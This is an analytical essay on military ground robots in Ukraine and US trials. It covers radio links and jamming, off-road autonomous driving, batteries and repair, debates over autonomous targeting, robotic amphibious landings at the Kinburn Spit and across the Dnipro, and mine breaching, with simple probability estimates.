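An operator with a 4-metre mast and a robot with a 1-metre antenna have a maximum radio range of 4.12 × (√4 + √1), or about 12 km. Doubling the height of the robot's antenna adds less than 2 km and makes the robot easier to spot. Replacing the mast with a relay at 100 metres extends the range to 4.12 × (√100 + √1), or about 45 km. These are upper limits for smooth ground. The real range is far shorter, since a two-metre bank beside the road can cut off a robot well inside the horizon. The operator of the armed robot that reportedly held a position for 45 days sat some 10 km away, according to Washington Technology. A direct link could cover that distance only over very flat, open ground.

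The relay is usually a drone, though a mast on a hill or a tall building also works. It gets the signal over banks and trees, but it adds a second radio hop that the enemy can jam. The enemy can also shoot down a drone, and a small one has to land for a new battery. If one drone serves five robots, all five lose contact with their operators when it comes down.

A satellite link avoids most terrain because the robot's antenna points at the sky. Andrii Kopach, who planned the robot attack on the school in Kupiansk, wants links that are digital, protected, redundant and independent of terrain, by which he means satellites or wide mesh networks, where each radio relays the others' messages. He said this under his call sign in an interview that Фокус's *Украина развивает технологии НРК* (2025) summarises. But a satellite link fails under a roof or thick tree cover, and an outage at the provider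 can stop every robot that depends on it, so some vehicles carry several links. The ULTRA, an American self-driving vehicle, can use mesh radio, 5G and satellite, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Overland AI demonstrates autonomous maneuver and battlefield networking in joint military exercise*.

Optical fibre solves the jamming problem completely, because no transmitter can interfere with the light inside the thin glass cable that the robot unrolls behind it. However, the cable's length limits the robot's range, and RAND lists blast, shrapnel and rough ground among the things that can cut it. A robot that turns round may also drive over its own cable. The German Goliath had much the same weakness in 1942. Kopach considers fibre too expensive and too easily damaged for regular use, but would accept it for special missions.

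A working link can still be too slow. Kopach says that if the delay reaches 150 milliseconds, the operator has to stop the robot and wait for the delay to fall to 60–80. This is probably because the operator keeps correcting the steering from an old picture, so each correction comes too late. The distance covered during the delay is hardly the problem, since a robot moving at 10 km/h travels only about 40 centimetres in 150 milliseconds.

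The picture is also poor, since a camera close to the ground shows mostly grass. The Ukrainian firm ComBat Vision sells an external compass for 3,500 hryvnias and software that projects the map and landmarks onto the robot's video, according to Militarnyi's *Combat Vision Integrates Situational Awareness System into Ratel and Tencore UGVs*. These products suggest that operators don't always know which way their robot is facing.

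Sources disagree about whether ground robots are easier or harder to jam than aircraft. Kirichenko (2026), in *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*, calls them harder to jam, while 24 Канал describes their radio environment as much more difficult. Neither gives measurements, but the horizon formula suggests that both could be right. A jammer on a 4-metre mast has a clear line to a drone flying at a height of 100 metres from up to 49 km away, but to a robot with a 1-metre antenna from no more than 12 km. A bank that blocks the operator's signal may also block the jammer's. But the operator's signal is often weak when it reaches the robot, so a nearby jammer needs less power to drown it out.

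### How a vehicle drives itself off road

A robot that steers itself doesn't need a continuous video link. Self-driving taxis already steer themselves in cities, but they have lane markings, detailed maps and a surface that will bear their weight. Stuart Young, who managed DARPA's off-road driving programme RACER, says in AFCEA's *DARPA Envisions Commercial Uses for Autonomous Off-Road Vehicles* that his vehicles had no such structure. Even the best available maps left out details the vehicles needed, and would soon be out of date in a war.

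The vehicle starts by sensing its surroundings. RACER's vehicles carried several lidars (which measure distance with laser pulses), colour and infrared cameras, pairs of cameras for measuring depth, radar, and inertial sensors that measure acceleration and turning. These sensors collected four terabytes of data an hour, according to DARPA (2022). That is about nine gigabits a second, far more than a front-line radio could send to a distant computer, so the computing has to happen on board. This makes the robot more expensive and complicated.

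The software uses this data to build a map of passable ground. A typical program divides the terrain into small squares and rates how hard each is to cross, based on slope, roughness and what seems to be there. Height alone can mislead it. Tall grass looks like a wall in lidar data, though a vehicle can drive through it, while a ditch may show up only as a gap in the measurements. Trained image recognition helps tell grass from rock, but it works only for categories the developers have included. Young admitted that his software had no category for barbed-wire fences, a serious omission for a military vehicle.

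The vehicle's map always has blank areas, such as the ground beyond a crest. RACER's software predicted what probably lay there from the terrain it had already seen, and slowed down when the evidence was ambiguous, according to DARPA's *RACER’s finish line* (2026). This lets the vehicle go faster than it would if it slowed down at every blank area, but the predictions are occasionally wrong.

The software then finds the easiest route across the map and works out how to steer along it. At speed, a short route may tip the vehicle over. *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026) addresses this with model predictive control, which simulates the vehicle's next few seconds under different steering commands, carries out the start of the best one and then recalculates. Delay also matters without a radio link, because the vehicle has moved by the time the computer finishes. *AlphaTruck* (2026), which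 describes a one-fifth-scale test vehicle that drove itself at 6–10 metres a second, lists good algorithms, compensation for delay, computer cooling and ease of repair among the requirements for reliable driving.

Finally, the robot needs a plan for when things go wrong. If a fallen tree blocks the way, it can try another route, back out or call for help, but calling for help requires a radio link, which autonomy was supposed to make unnecessary. Without satellite navigation, the robot has to estimate its position from wheel turns, inertial sensors and camera images, and the errors add up. An error of one per cent of the distance travelled would put the robot 200 metres off after 20 km, unless it recognised a landmark and corrected its estimate.

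### Trials without an enemy

RACER ran from 2021 to early 2026 and produced the best public figures on off-road driving at military speeds. DARPA gave several teams the same vehicles and sensors, so differences in results came mainly from software. The figures below come from DARPA's *RACER’s Off-Road Autonomous Vehicles Teams Expand to a Second Course Location* (2022), *RACER’s off-road autonomous vehicles teams navigate third test* (2023) and *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024). For comparison, the last row covers a prototype Moon rover that NASA tested in the Californian desert.

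| Trial | Terrain | Distance | Speed | Human interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACER, March 2022 | Desert, California | Over 40 runs of about 3 km | Just under 32 km/h at most | No public figure |
| RACER, March 2023 | Desert with rocks, bushes and ditches, California | 396 km in over 55 runs | 16 km/h on average, about 40 at most | Fewer than before, no public figure |
| RACER, late 2023 | Trees, slopes, ditches and creeks, Texas | Over 240 km in over 30 runs | 48 km/h at most | No public figure |
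| NASA's ERNEST rover | Desert, California | 26 km in 37 hours of driving | 1 km/h at most | "Minimal" |

The Texas runs are the most impressive, because neither team had worked in the area or seen any sensor data from it, and DARPA allowed no practice before the official courses. The vehicles had nobody on board and did equally well at night. DARPA also brought a 12-ton tracked vehicle to Texas, which had the easier task of following a route. It covered more than 30 miles, mainly to test its controls and collect data.

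The average of 16 km/h in 2023 is well below the roughly 28 km/h that Young gives for an Abrams tank driving cross-country. The number of interventions would be a better measure of reliability, but DARPA hasn't published it. For the first phase, DARPA had aimed for an average of 18 km/h and no more than one human intervention every 2 km. That limit would have allowed about 200 interventions over the 396 km driven in March 2023.

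Intervening is easy in a trial. In March 2023, a safety operator followed in a chase vehicle and could deal with problems on the spot. At the front, a robot that needed help every 2 km would need it ten times on a 20 km supply run. If jamming covered half the route, about five of those requests would not get through, and the robot might be lost the first time that happened.

Recent US Army trials involved more realistic tasks but produced fewer numbers. Santora's *AI on the battlefield* (2025) reports that soldiers ran 15 missions with two ULTRA vehicles at Fort Leonard Wood, Missouri, by day and night. Some soldiers took less than three minutes to plan two simultaneous missions with more than 20 checkpoints. Defence Blog's *Overland AI showcases drone-ready combat vehicle* reports that soldiers in another 2025 exercise used self-driving software on a load carrier for two weeks. In the country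 of Georgia, an ULTRA delivered cargo and drove in convoy without satellite navigation, according to NextGen Defense.

Overland AI (2026), the maker of the ULTRA, reports that two of its vehicles got past berms, ditches, tank walls and minefields in the Moroccan desert in the spring of 2026. The release gives no distance, speed or number of interventions. The accounts of the missions at Fort Leonard Wood and the two weeks with the load carrier also come largely from the company. They are fair evidence that soldiers can learn to use the system quickly, but they provide little evidence of how often it fails.

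Academic tests can be easier still. The vehicle in *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* drove over rough ground at 5 metres a second, but it had very precise satellite positioning, a finished model of the terrain and a safety driver on board. This is a reasonable way to test steering software, though it leaves out most of what makes driving at the front difficult, including finding out what the ground looks like.

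The main thing missing from all these trials is an enemy trying to make the robot fail. An enemy can jam satellite navigation at the worst moment, mine a track overnight after seeing robots use it, shell a road after the robot's map was made, or send a drone when a robot hesitates at an obstacle. The closest RACER came to this was a live exercise in November 2025, when soldiers playing the enemy force used its vehicles for long-range reconnaissance. DARPA quotes a sergeant who was happy with the vehicles, but doesn't say how many of them the other side found or would have destroyed.

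### Self-driving supply runs in Ukraine

Ukrainian units have tried autonomous driving in combat. The best-documented case is a supply run in the Kharkiv sector in October 2026 by the "Lava" regiment, part of the Khartiia Corps. The robot drove 93% of a 20-kilometre route by itself and an operator drove the other 1.4 km, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *"Лава" вперше в історії провела успішну місію НРК під керуванням штучного інтелекту* (2026). The operator could also correct the route and set the speed for particular stretches.

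Before the supply robot set out, another robot had driven the route and scanned it with a lidar to make a 3D model. The supply robot followed this model and used its cameras to look for the road, its edges and any obstacles. Somebody presumably had to steer or supervise the first robot, so the method saves work only on a route that a unit uses repeatedly. This task is much easier than RACER's Texas runs, but it may be the right one for supply, because deliveries go to the same places again and again.

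Some later reports exaggerated the result. UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* says that the robot covered nearly 20 km without operator intervention, which leaves out the 1.4 km that an operator drove. That stretch matters because an operator is most likely to take over where the driving is hardest. If the radio link had been down there, the robot might never have arrived.

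Khartiia called this the first mission of its kind in combat. A month later, the Ukrainian manufacturer Tencore announced that its TerMIT robots had driven a front-line route with the Achilles brigade in late August, using a navigation module called AI KIT. Tencore described this as the world's first. Katola (2026) points out in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* that the company had said only "maybe" and had named no unit in an interview published on 11 November. If the August date is right, Khartiia's mission wasn't the first, though the two systems and tasks may differ enough for both claims to be defensible.

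Tencore says its mission lasted 17 hours but doesn't give the distance or say how much of the driving the software did. Even at walking pace, driving continuously for that long would cover about 80 km, so the time probably includes long stops. UNIAN's *В Україні вперше у світі НРК виконав місію під керуванням штучного інтелекту* (2026) describes how the module works. The module looks for roads or ruts left by other vehicles, judges whether the robot can get through, and estimates the size of obstacles such as fallen trees and wrecks. If the robot can't go on, it follows a rule set in advance. A thermal camera provides the picture at night and in bad weather.

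The company says the module's main purpose is to let a mission continue after the robot has lost both its operator and its navigation coordinates. According to UNIAN, though, the developers are still working on fully autonomous driving without GPS. Perhaps the robot can already manage short gaps in satellite navigation but not a whole journey without it. In the spring of 2026, Defense One cited John Hardie, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, who understood that the Ukrainians had experimented with autonomous ground navigation but hadn't yet made it reliable.

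The module is still rare, but it is spreading. Tencore had given units more than 20 sets by November 2026 and was preparing another 210, according to LB.ua's *Tencore готує до серійного виробництва модулі AI KIT для автономного керування НРК* (2026). These sets amount to about one for every hundred robots that the defence ministry had contracted for by August. In December, Tencore made the module standard equipment on new TerMIT 2.0 robots, according to LB.ua's *Tencore інтегрує модулі AI KIT у базову комплектацію всіх нових НРК TerMIT* (2026). The company now calls it an operator-assistance system, which seems more accurate than "AI-controlled robot".

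Tencore's engineers first trained the software to tell ruts in snow from open ground, and in spring they turned to forest roads and broken tracks. They still want it to recognise possible mines. Old tracks are the easiest ground to drive on, and they prove that a vehicle once got through. But following them is risky until the software can recognise possible mines, because the enemy can also see the tracks and mine them.

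### Batteries, repairs and visibility

Battery charge limits ground robots however good their driving software is. "There is never enough of it," an official of Ukraine's Third Army Corps told Washington Technology, and units respond with bigger batteries or two to four per robot. Each extra battery leaves less weight for ammunition. Kottasová and colleagues note that ground robots have much longer battery lives than aerial drones, partly because a parked robot needs no power to stay in place. The AI KIT draws on the robot's own power supply and keeps running during stops, though heavy loads use far more power.

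Long missions make this worse. Veselyi says a mission can last up to a day and a half, which leaves little reserve for a detour or a wait under trees until a drone goes away. The armed robot in the 45-day defence also needed reloading every 48 hours, according to Kirichenko. None of the driving systems described above can replace a thrown track or clear a jammed gun.

Repair also affects which sensors are worth buying. RACER's vehicles carried several lidars and a protected box of graphics processors. That equipment makes sense on a vehicle that an army expects to keep, but less sense on a robot that the enemy may destroy on its next supply run. Kopach wants lidars, radars, ultrasonic sensors and stereo cameras on his robots, but insists they be cheap and easy to repair, given a robot's average working life.

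Sensors can also make a robot easier to find. In FreightWaves' *Teradar pushes Summit sensor closer to serialization with new OEM deal*, Matt Carey, head of the sensor company Teradar, compares a lidar's laser to a beacon that any nearby drone can trace. He sells a rival sensor and was talking about lasers that search the sky for drones, so the danger to a robot that scans the road may be smaller. Thermal and ordinary cameras give off no signal, which is one advantage of the AI KIT's simpler equipment.

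A robot that transmits nothing is still visible. According to RAND, the enemy can see and hit almost anything that moves within 20 km of the front, and the Russians apparently spotted the 28 robots near Lyman on their way. Ground robots are lower and smaller than trucks, which helps, but they are usually slower. At 10 km/h, a robot needs two hours to cross that zone. Autonomous driving could even lengthen the journey if the software stops the robot to analyze every branch.

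### From driving to attacking

Lost links have clearly pushed Ukrainian developers towards robots that drive themselves. Tencore gives signal loss as the reason for its module, and Kopach lists less dependence on Starlink among the benefits of his. A stronger claim is that jamming will also push armies towards robots that choose their own targets, because an operator can't approve a shot when the link is jammed.

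For most robots the problem doesn't arise, because they never attack anything. In July 2026 Tencore's co-founder Roman Tkachenko told Rozouvan, in *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in “small numbers” in combat roles*, that only "a very small number" of its robots did combat work, though he expected more. A robot full of explosives doesn't need to choose a target either if a commander has marked a dugout on a map. Software could drive it there without a link and detonate it. A person has still chosen the place, though prisoners or civilians may be in the dugout by the time the robot arrives.

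Asking permission to fire also requires much less of a radio link than steering by video, which needs a fast, continuous signal. To approve a shot, an operator may need only one clear picture and a way to answer. A compressed photograph of 100 kilobytes takes 80 seconds to send at 10 kilobits a second, which is too slow for driving but fast enough for a question about a bunker. A self-driving robot could also return to a place with a signal before it asks. In these cases, letting the robot drive itself makes it easier to leave the decision to fire with a person.

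The claim is strongest for a robot with a gun facing moving people. A soldier running between craters won't be in the same place 80 seconds later, so a robot guarding a road under heavy jamming either fires on its own or lets him pass. An army short of infantry might well let the robot fire on its own, though it could also send a relay drone, lay a cable or mine the road.

Choosing targets also takes abilities that a robot doesn't gain just by driving itself. Young said that even detecting and avoiding enemy forces would typically require "different sensing and different algorithms" from those RACER was working on. In the Moroccan trial, one ULTRA drove itself while carrying a remotely operated weapon station, which kept driving separate from control of the weapon. Terminal guidance separates movement from targeting in much the same way for aerial drones. Jamming in Ukraine had been severe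 for years when a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, found no system there that finds, selects and attacks targets entirely by itself, as The Decoder reports in *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*.

Political and moral objections hold armies back as well. The defence analyst Olena Kryzhanivska told Washington Technology that Ukrainians oppose letting ground robots decide to kill, because children and elderly people still live near the fighting. That restraint could weaken if the war went badly. *93% маршруту без оператора* reports that the Lava regiment already plans to extend its autonomous missions to evacuation and combat tasks, but doesn't specify who would control the weapons. "Combat tasks" could mean only driving a gun to a position where an operator takes over.

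Kopach predicted in November 2025 that fully autonomous combat robots were about three years away. He thought the tools might exist in half that time and that armies would have them in large numbers only in the early 2030s. His nearer-term aim is for one dispatcher to handle several robots. That could change who in practice decides to fire, even if the rules stay the same, because a dispatcher watching six robots who gets two requests to fire at once has less time for each than an operator with one robot and a good signal.

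## Amphibious landings and the clearing of obstacles

On 13 July 2026 a Ukrainian brigade released a video of one uncrewed boat landing one robot, armed with a single machine gun, on the Kinburn Spit, a strip of sand on the Black Sea coast that Russia had occupied since 2022. Two weeks later Brian Kerg, who plans operations for the US Marine Corps, took the video as a sign that machines will soon lead landings on defended shores. He was giving his own opinion, in *The First Waves of Amphibious Assault Will Be Unmanned* (Kerg, 2026).

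### The stages of an opposed landing

An opposed landing is an amphibious assault on a shore that the enemy defends. It has roughly six stages:

1. Reconnaissance: the attacker measures the depth of the water and the slope of the beach, checks whether the sand will carry vehicles, and looks for mines, obstacles and defenders.
2. Mine and obstacle clearance: engineers open lanes through the water and across the beach, and mark them for the boats behind.
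3. Crossing: the landing force travels from its ships to the shore.
4. First wave: the first troops land under fire and attack the nearest defenders.
5. Lodgement: the force takes and holds an area ashore large enough for more troops and supplies to follow.
6. Break-out: the force leaves the lodgement and attacks objectives inland, such as a port or an airfield.

In the Pacific during the Second World War, the US Navy's underwater demolition teams scouted beaches and blew up obstacles before the Marines arrived. Kerg explains why the later stages were so dangerous. Troops can't fight while they are crossing, and their ships must stay near the beach to land and supply them. The first troops ashore are disorganised and easy to hit. Command passes from one officer to another in the middle of the operation, and bad weather can ruin any plan. The attacker starts to gain the advantage only once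 a large force is ashore.

Missiles have made landings more dangerous, because a defender who hits one large ship may kill thousands of soldiers before they land. The United States dropped a plan to land two Marine brigades near Kuwait City in 1991, largely because of Iraqi mines and anti-ship missiles. Russia gathered landing ships off Odesa in 2022 and withdrew them after Ukraine sank the cruiser Moskva and hit other vessels. According to Kerg, the last known landing by at least a brigade against a seriously defended area was Sri Lanka's Operation Balavegaya in 1991, and the defending Tamil Tigers had nothing that could threaten the ships. The 35 years since then support his argument somewhat weakly, because few wars in that time have depended on taking a coast, and in 1991 the American-led coalition could reach Kuwait overland.

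Small crossings are dangerous too. *Four boats, two soldiers each, under cover of fog* (Mukhina, 2026) reports a Russian attempt to land in the city of Kherson that ended with one soldier dead and three captured. Alim Kerimov, a Ukrainian marine colonel, counted up to 200 Russian boat movements in the Kherson region in 2025 but only about 22 in the first half of 2026 (UA.News, *Ukrainian marines are advancing along the left bank of the Kherson region*, 2026). He thinks the Russians have turned to drones, aircraft and artillery because their attacks kept failing.

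Uncrewed systems have carried out parts of the first four stages. The table shows the main cases, including a Marine Corps experiment at Red Beach, California, and a Ukrainian attack across the Dnipro River.

| Stage | In combat | In exercises and trials |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | A drone filmed the Kinburn beach from above | Aerial drones and robotic submarines at Red Beach, 2017 |
| Mine and obstacle clearance | Remote-controlled robots cleared mines on land near Lyman, 2026 | US Army trials on land |
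| Crossing | A boat carried one robot to Kinburn, and a drone flew one over the Dnipro, 2026 | Amphibious vehicles at Red Beach |
| First wave | One robot fired a machine gun at Kinburn, and one exploded beside the Dnipro | An armed robot at Red Beach |
| Lodgement | Nobody had shown it by July 2026, according to Kerg | The same |
| Break-out | Nobody had shown it by July 2026, according to Kerg | The same |

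### The Kinburn Spit mission

*Ukraine Lands Armed Robot Ashore In Russian-Held Territory Via Drone Boat* (Newdick, 2026) describes a small vessel with an outboard motor that runs onto the beach and lowers a bow ramp. A wheeled robot drives ashore. It takes up a position in nearby vegetation and the boat leaves, according to Naval News' *History in the Making*. Ukraine's 123rd Territorial Defence Brigade filmed the mission from the boat, the robot and an aerial drone.

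The next shot shows the robot at the water's edge, firing along the beach at something in the distance. Naval News counts at least three rounds, two of which hit the sand in front of the target. The last round seems to have been a tracer, which glows in flight, and its curved path suggests that the robot was firing at the limit of its range. The video is good evidence that the robot got ashore and its gun worked, but it doesn't show that the robot hit its target.

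People controlled at least part of the mission remotely. AzerNEWS' *Ukraine carries out world's first sea drone combat robot landing* refers to a "remotely controlled sea platform", and Dnes.bg (2026), relaying a Business Insider report, also reports that the brigade guided the boat remotely. Kerg calls the machine gun remote-controlled. None of these accounts explains how the robot drove up the beach, though an operator could have steered it using its camera.

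The brigade hasn't disclosed whether software found the target or kept the gun on it. The robot looked to Newdick like a Rys, a model from the Ukrainian firm Roboneers. Robots of this type typically carry a computer that corrects the aim and AI that helps detect, track and engage targets. The footage described by Naval News shows only that nobody was on board, although the publication calls the raid "completely automated".

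Many basic facts are missing:

- The brigade gave no date for the mission, only for the video.
- It didn't identify the target. Naval News thinks the robot may have been firing towards a place called Pokrovski Khutory, but bases this on a resemblance in the terrain.
- It gave no details of damage or casualties, according to York (2026), in *'A new era of war begins'*. Baird Maritime's *Ukraine reports amphibious operation using only unmanned vehicles* is cautious enough to call it a "supposed operation".
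- The video doesn't show anyone recovering the robot. A boat may have come back for it later, off camera.

The most important unknown is whether anyone was defending the beach. Five weeks before the video came out, Atesh, a Ukrainian partisan group, claimed that Russia's 337th Airborne Regiment was leaving the northern and western parts of the spit because food, fuel and ammunition had stopped arriving. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, June 8, 2026* (2026) relayed the claim but noted that a spokesman for Ukraine's southern command could neither confirm nor deny it. On 25 June the command announced that Russian troops were retreating under heavy fire and that a Ukrainian flag was flying on the spit.

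The Ukrainian Navy's spokesman, Dmytro Pletenchuk, was more careful. He said the Russians had given up some positions but were still in the area and fighting, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian troops raise flag on Kinburn Spit in Mykolaiv Oblast* (2026). In NV's *Navy Spokesperson details Kinburn Spit situation after flag video emerges*, he also accepted that they might return to those positions. The flag is poor evidence that Ukrainian soldiers could land safely. The Ukrainian mapping project DeepState pointed out that a drone had dropped it, according to the Conflict Intelligence Team's *Sitrep for June 22-26, 2026* (2026).

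Later statements suggest that the Russians either never left or came back. Korabelov.info's *Kinburn has become a trap for the Russians* (2026) reports that on 8 August a Ukrainian commander estimated that up to 2,500 Russian servicemen were on the Kinburn peninsula and said that reserves were on their way. In November Pletenchuk said that Russia was still using the spit to block shipping, according to UA.News' *The Dnipro has effectively become the front line*. Russian soldiers were probably somewhere on the peninsula in July, but it is much larger than the spit at its tip, so they may not have been within range of the robot's gun.

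Kerg describes the mission as the first completely uncrewed amphibious assault. If nobody held that beach, the landing was unopposed. Newdick suggests that it may have been reconnaissance, a demonstration of the technology, or both. A robot can be useful for reconnaissance even if it hits nothing, because anyone who shoots at it gives away a position. Ukrainian forces had already attacked the spit without crews in May 2024, when they fired Grad rockets from sea drones at Russian positions there, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine put armed robot on Russian-held ground. Naval drone was landing craft* (2026).

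### Across the Dnipro by air

A Ukrainian attack across the Dnipro, made public in November 2026, provides better evidence of robots operating against an enemy. UNN's *Marines deployed a ground robot on the occupied left bank* (2026) gives the Ukrainian Navy's account. A heavy drone called Perun carried a small ground robot with a 7 kg explosive charge to the Russian-held bank. As the robot drove to a building used by Russian drone pilots, its camera and the drones above found other Russian positions, and FPV drones attacked them. The robot reached the entrance, a Russian soldier came out, and an operator detonated the charge.

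The Navy says that the robot covered the route "independently". It also says that communications survived the flight, and 24 Kanal's *Десант с помощью дрона и 7 килограммов взрывчатки* (2026) specifies that this means the link to the operators. As with the robots that drones set down near Lyman, "independently" may only mean that no soldiers were nearby, and in either case a person chose when to kill.

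Flying over the river avoids the slow boat trip and the mines and obstacles at the water's edge, but it limits what the attacker can bring. A robot with 7 kg of explosive can destroy a doorway and kill whoever stands in it, but the explosion destroys the robot too. The raid left nothing behind that could hold the bank.

### The Marine Corps experiment of 2017

The US Marine Corps tested the idea of landing robots first long before the Kinburn mission, at Red Beach in Camp Pendleton, California, from 19 to 28 April 2017. According to Defense One's *Marines*, small quadcopters flew ahead of large amphibious vehicles. One vehicle came out of the sea and released a MUTT, a ground robot with a heavy machine gun. Another MUTT launched a quadcopter. Puma reconnaissance drones passed target data to Switchblades, small aircraft that fly into their targets and explode.

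After several minutes the Marines considered the beach taken, and troops walked in from the north. The exercise covered more of a landing than the Kinburn mission did and used far more kinds of machine, but no enemy opposed it.

The Marines found it harder to connect the machines than to arm them. Robots, troops and commanders needed the same information about the battle, sent over links that an enemy couldn't intercept or block. Products from different manufacturers often couldn't exchange data securely and reliably, and Defense One judged this a bigger problem than AI in many areas. Satellite images could take up to 24 hours to reach troops, and a Navy laboratory hoped to cut this to 30 minutes.

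At Kinburn, the Ukrainians largely avoided this problem by using very few machines. With one boat, one robot and one drone overhead, a few operators can coordinate by voice. A hundred boats would bring back the difficulties of 2017, and a real enemy would also jam the links.

The Marine Corps moved away from large opposed landings after 2020 because it thought missiles had made them too dangerous. In a more recent concept for 2040–2045, its Warfighting Laboratory expects amphibious operations to use more uncrewed systems. Kerg wants the Corps to reconsider those dates because it published the concept before Kinburn.

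### Clearing mines on land and at the beach

Breaching means opening a lane through mines and obstacles that the enemy is defending. Many of the machines military engineers use for this on land still have crews. Michael Carvelli, an engineer officer, describes the US Army's equipment in *Successful Large-Scale Combat Operations Require Artificially Intelligent Breaching Munitions* (2026). He wants the Army to buy something new, so he has a reason to stress the shortcomings of its current equipment, but his figures are specific.

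The Army's main machine for clearing obstacles is the Assault Breacher Vehicle, a converted Abrams tank with a crew. An armoured engineer company has two to four of them, and only 50–70% are ready at any time. If a company has two and each is ready 60% of the time, independently of the other, both are ready only 36% of the time. Carvelli assumes that a company can open just one lane for vehicles, with a second breacher in reserve. Lighter units use a truck to tow a trailer with a line charge, a string of explosives that a rocket pulls across the minefield. The truck has to drive up to the edge of the mines, where one anti-tank missile can stop it.

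The Army has at least one robotic breaching machine, the M160. An operator controls it remotely while its spinning chains beat the ground and set off mines. In the Sandhills experiments, engineers tested other uncrewed breaching machines that relied on lidar and a great deal of human control. These machines don't use AI, according to Carvelli, and the Army hasn't yet fielded any machine learning for breaching.

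His own proposal goes much further, and he admits that the munitions for it "do not exist yet". A swarm of aerial drones would photograph the enemy's obstacles, and software would recognise the mines and mark them on a map. A commander would choose where to break through. Small ground robots, perhaps 15 cm tall, would then drive up to the wire and mines and blow themselves up, while soldiers checked and corrected the process from a distance. If some robots failed, others could take their place, whereas a company with two breacher vehicles can't count on having a replacement.

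The best evidence that the software could work comes from researchers at Columbia University and Binghamton University. They trained a program that detected the Russian PFM-1, a small anti-personnel mine, with 91.8% accuracy in sand, grass and rubble. But they tested it in peacetime, on sites they had built themselves, with only one kind of mine. Troops usually scatter the PFM-1 on the surface, where it is visible to a camera, but they bury many other mines.

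Even 91.8% accuracy may be too low for a breach. "Accuracy" can mean several things, but suppose the program found 91.8% of the mines. If a lane contained ten mines and the program found or missed each one independently, it would find all ten only about 42% of the time (0.918¹⁰). More than half of such lanes would still contain at least one unmarked mine, so engineers would need a second method, such as driving an expendable robot down the lane before the troops.

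Mines are even harder to clear from a beach, because waves bury and move them, murky water hides them from cameras, and a flail's chains lose much of their force under water. After Russian troops destroyed the Kakhovka dam, for example, the Dnipro washed many mines and other munitions into the estuary around Kinburn, including anti-landing mines and river mines designed to float on an anchor line. UA.News reports that Pletenchuk told Ukrainian television the water is too dangerous to survey during the war, so nobody knows how far the minefields extend.

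An uncrewed first wave may need less clearance than a crewed one. Naval News mentions no mine-clearing in its step-by-step account of the Kinburn footage, and the boat reached the beach. An attacker can accept losing one boat in ten to mines if the boats are cheap and uncrewed, but not if each carries 30 marines. Each explosion also removes a mine. But somebody will still have to clear and check a lane before people follow.

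### Kerg's forecast

Kerg argues that machines should take over the first wave of a landing, where the risk is greatest, and expects people to follow. Boats for robots need no life support and little protection, so a country can build many small ones instead of a few large ships. If the enemy sinks them, the attacker can replace them quickly, and its government doesn't have to explain thousands of deaths. Kerg thinks such landings could involve forces comparable to a brigade or larger within one or two years, that is, by the summer of 2028 at the latest.

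The political part of the argument is plausible, but his evidence for it is thin. In 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone, and the United States called off its retaliation. He compares this with the loss of a crewed F-15E over Iran in April 2026, which he links to massive American strikes. But the two countries were in a crisis in 2019 and already at war in 2026, so the strikes may have had little to do with the crew.

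The forecast of brigade-sized landings looks too early. A brigade has several thousand soldiers, and Kerg doesn't say how many robots would match it. If it took 1,000, the number of robots in a landing would have to double about ten times from the single robot at Kinburn, or once every 2.4 months to get there in two years. Ukraine's monthly ground-robot missions, most of them supply runs on land, doubled about every 3.2 months between November 2025 and October 2026. At that rate, ten doublings would take until early 2029.

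A brigade-sized landing would need hundreds of boats as well as the robots, and with today's remote control it might need an operator and a video link for every robot. The supply of robots is probably not the main obstacle, since Ukraine already orders them by the thousand. The largest robot attack on land since Kerg wrote apparently involved only 28 robots. It took place near Lyman and failed.

Kerg concedes that nobody knows whether robots could stabilise a lodgement, expand it or break out of it. Robot assaults inland in Ukraine have usually needed soldiers to occupy the ground afterwards. UA.News quotes Kerimov describing how marines on the Dnipro secured a foothold, consolidated it, handed it over to other units and moved on. This work requires people who can judge when a position is safe enough to hand over.

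This concession is a problem for the rest of his argument. People arriving in a second wave need ships, and the defender's anti-ship missiles may be a hundred kilometres inland, far beyond the reach of a robot on the beach. A defender could fight the robots with cheap drones and save the missiles for the troopships. The robots help the second wave only if they destroy the missiles, draw their fire or make it possible for people to arrive in smaller craft. They might do some of this, especially if defenders give away their positions by shooting at them.

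He also accepts that people will have to maintain and repair the machines. Most ground robots in Ukraine last only about a day. On a beach, salt water and sand would add to the wear, and the nearest workshop would be across the water. The second wave would therefore have to bring batteries and mechanics and arrive within about a day, while enough of the first wave was still working to protect it.

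The defender can use drones too, which is probably Carvelli's most serious concession. Naval News points out that sea drones and FPV drones let a defender watch and attack a long coast without spreading out its troops. Explosive drones are also cheap, at hundreds of dollars each by Carvelli's estimate. If a drone costs 500 dollars and a robot costs 30,000, the defender could use up to 60 drones on each robot before spending more than the attacker, even without counting the boat.

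Kerg replies that an attacker with more factories could overwhelm the defenders at one beach or land in more places than they can cover. Choosing where to land does help the attacker, because FPV drones have a limited range. A defender with a long coast needs pilots and stocks of drones at many points along it, while the attacker can gather its boats at one. This advantage lasts only until the defender notices the boats and brings in more drones. Kerg is probably right that armies will send machines ashore first when they can, but those machines are much less likely to open the way for a large human force within two years.

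### Six stages at 90 per cent

A simple calculation shows why one successful landing says little about a whole operation, and what larger numbers would change. Suppose that each of the six stages succeeds 90% of the time and that failures are independent. The landing as a whole then succeeds with a probability of

0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

or 53%. To raise this to 90%, every stage would have to succeed about 98.3% of the time. The 90% is only an assumption, and real stages would differ.

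Suppose the attacker sends several machines, each of which must get through all six stages on its own. The chance that at least one succeeds is 78% with two machines and 95% with four. The attacker does better still if machines can replace one another at every stage, so that a robot whose boat sinks behind it can work with any other boat. With two interchangeable machines per stage, a stage fails only when both fail, so each stage succeeds 99% of the time and the whole sequence succeeds 94% of the time.

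Only one machine has to succeed to blow up a bunker, but a lodgement needs many to arrive and keep working. If the attacker sends ten and needs eight, the chance of success is only about 8%. Sending twenty raises it to about 92%. Large numbers can therefore make up for unreliable machines if the attacker is willing to lose about half of them.

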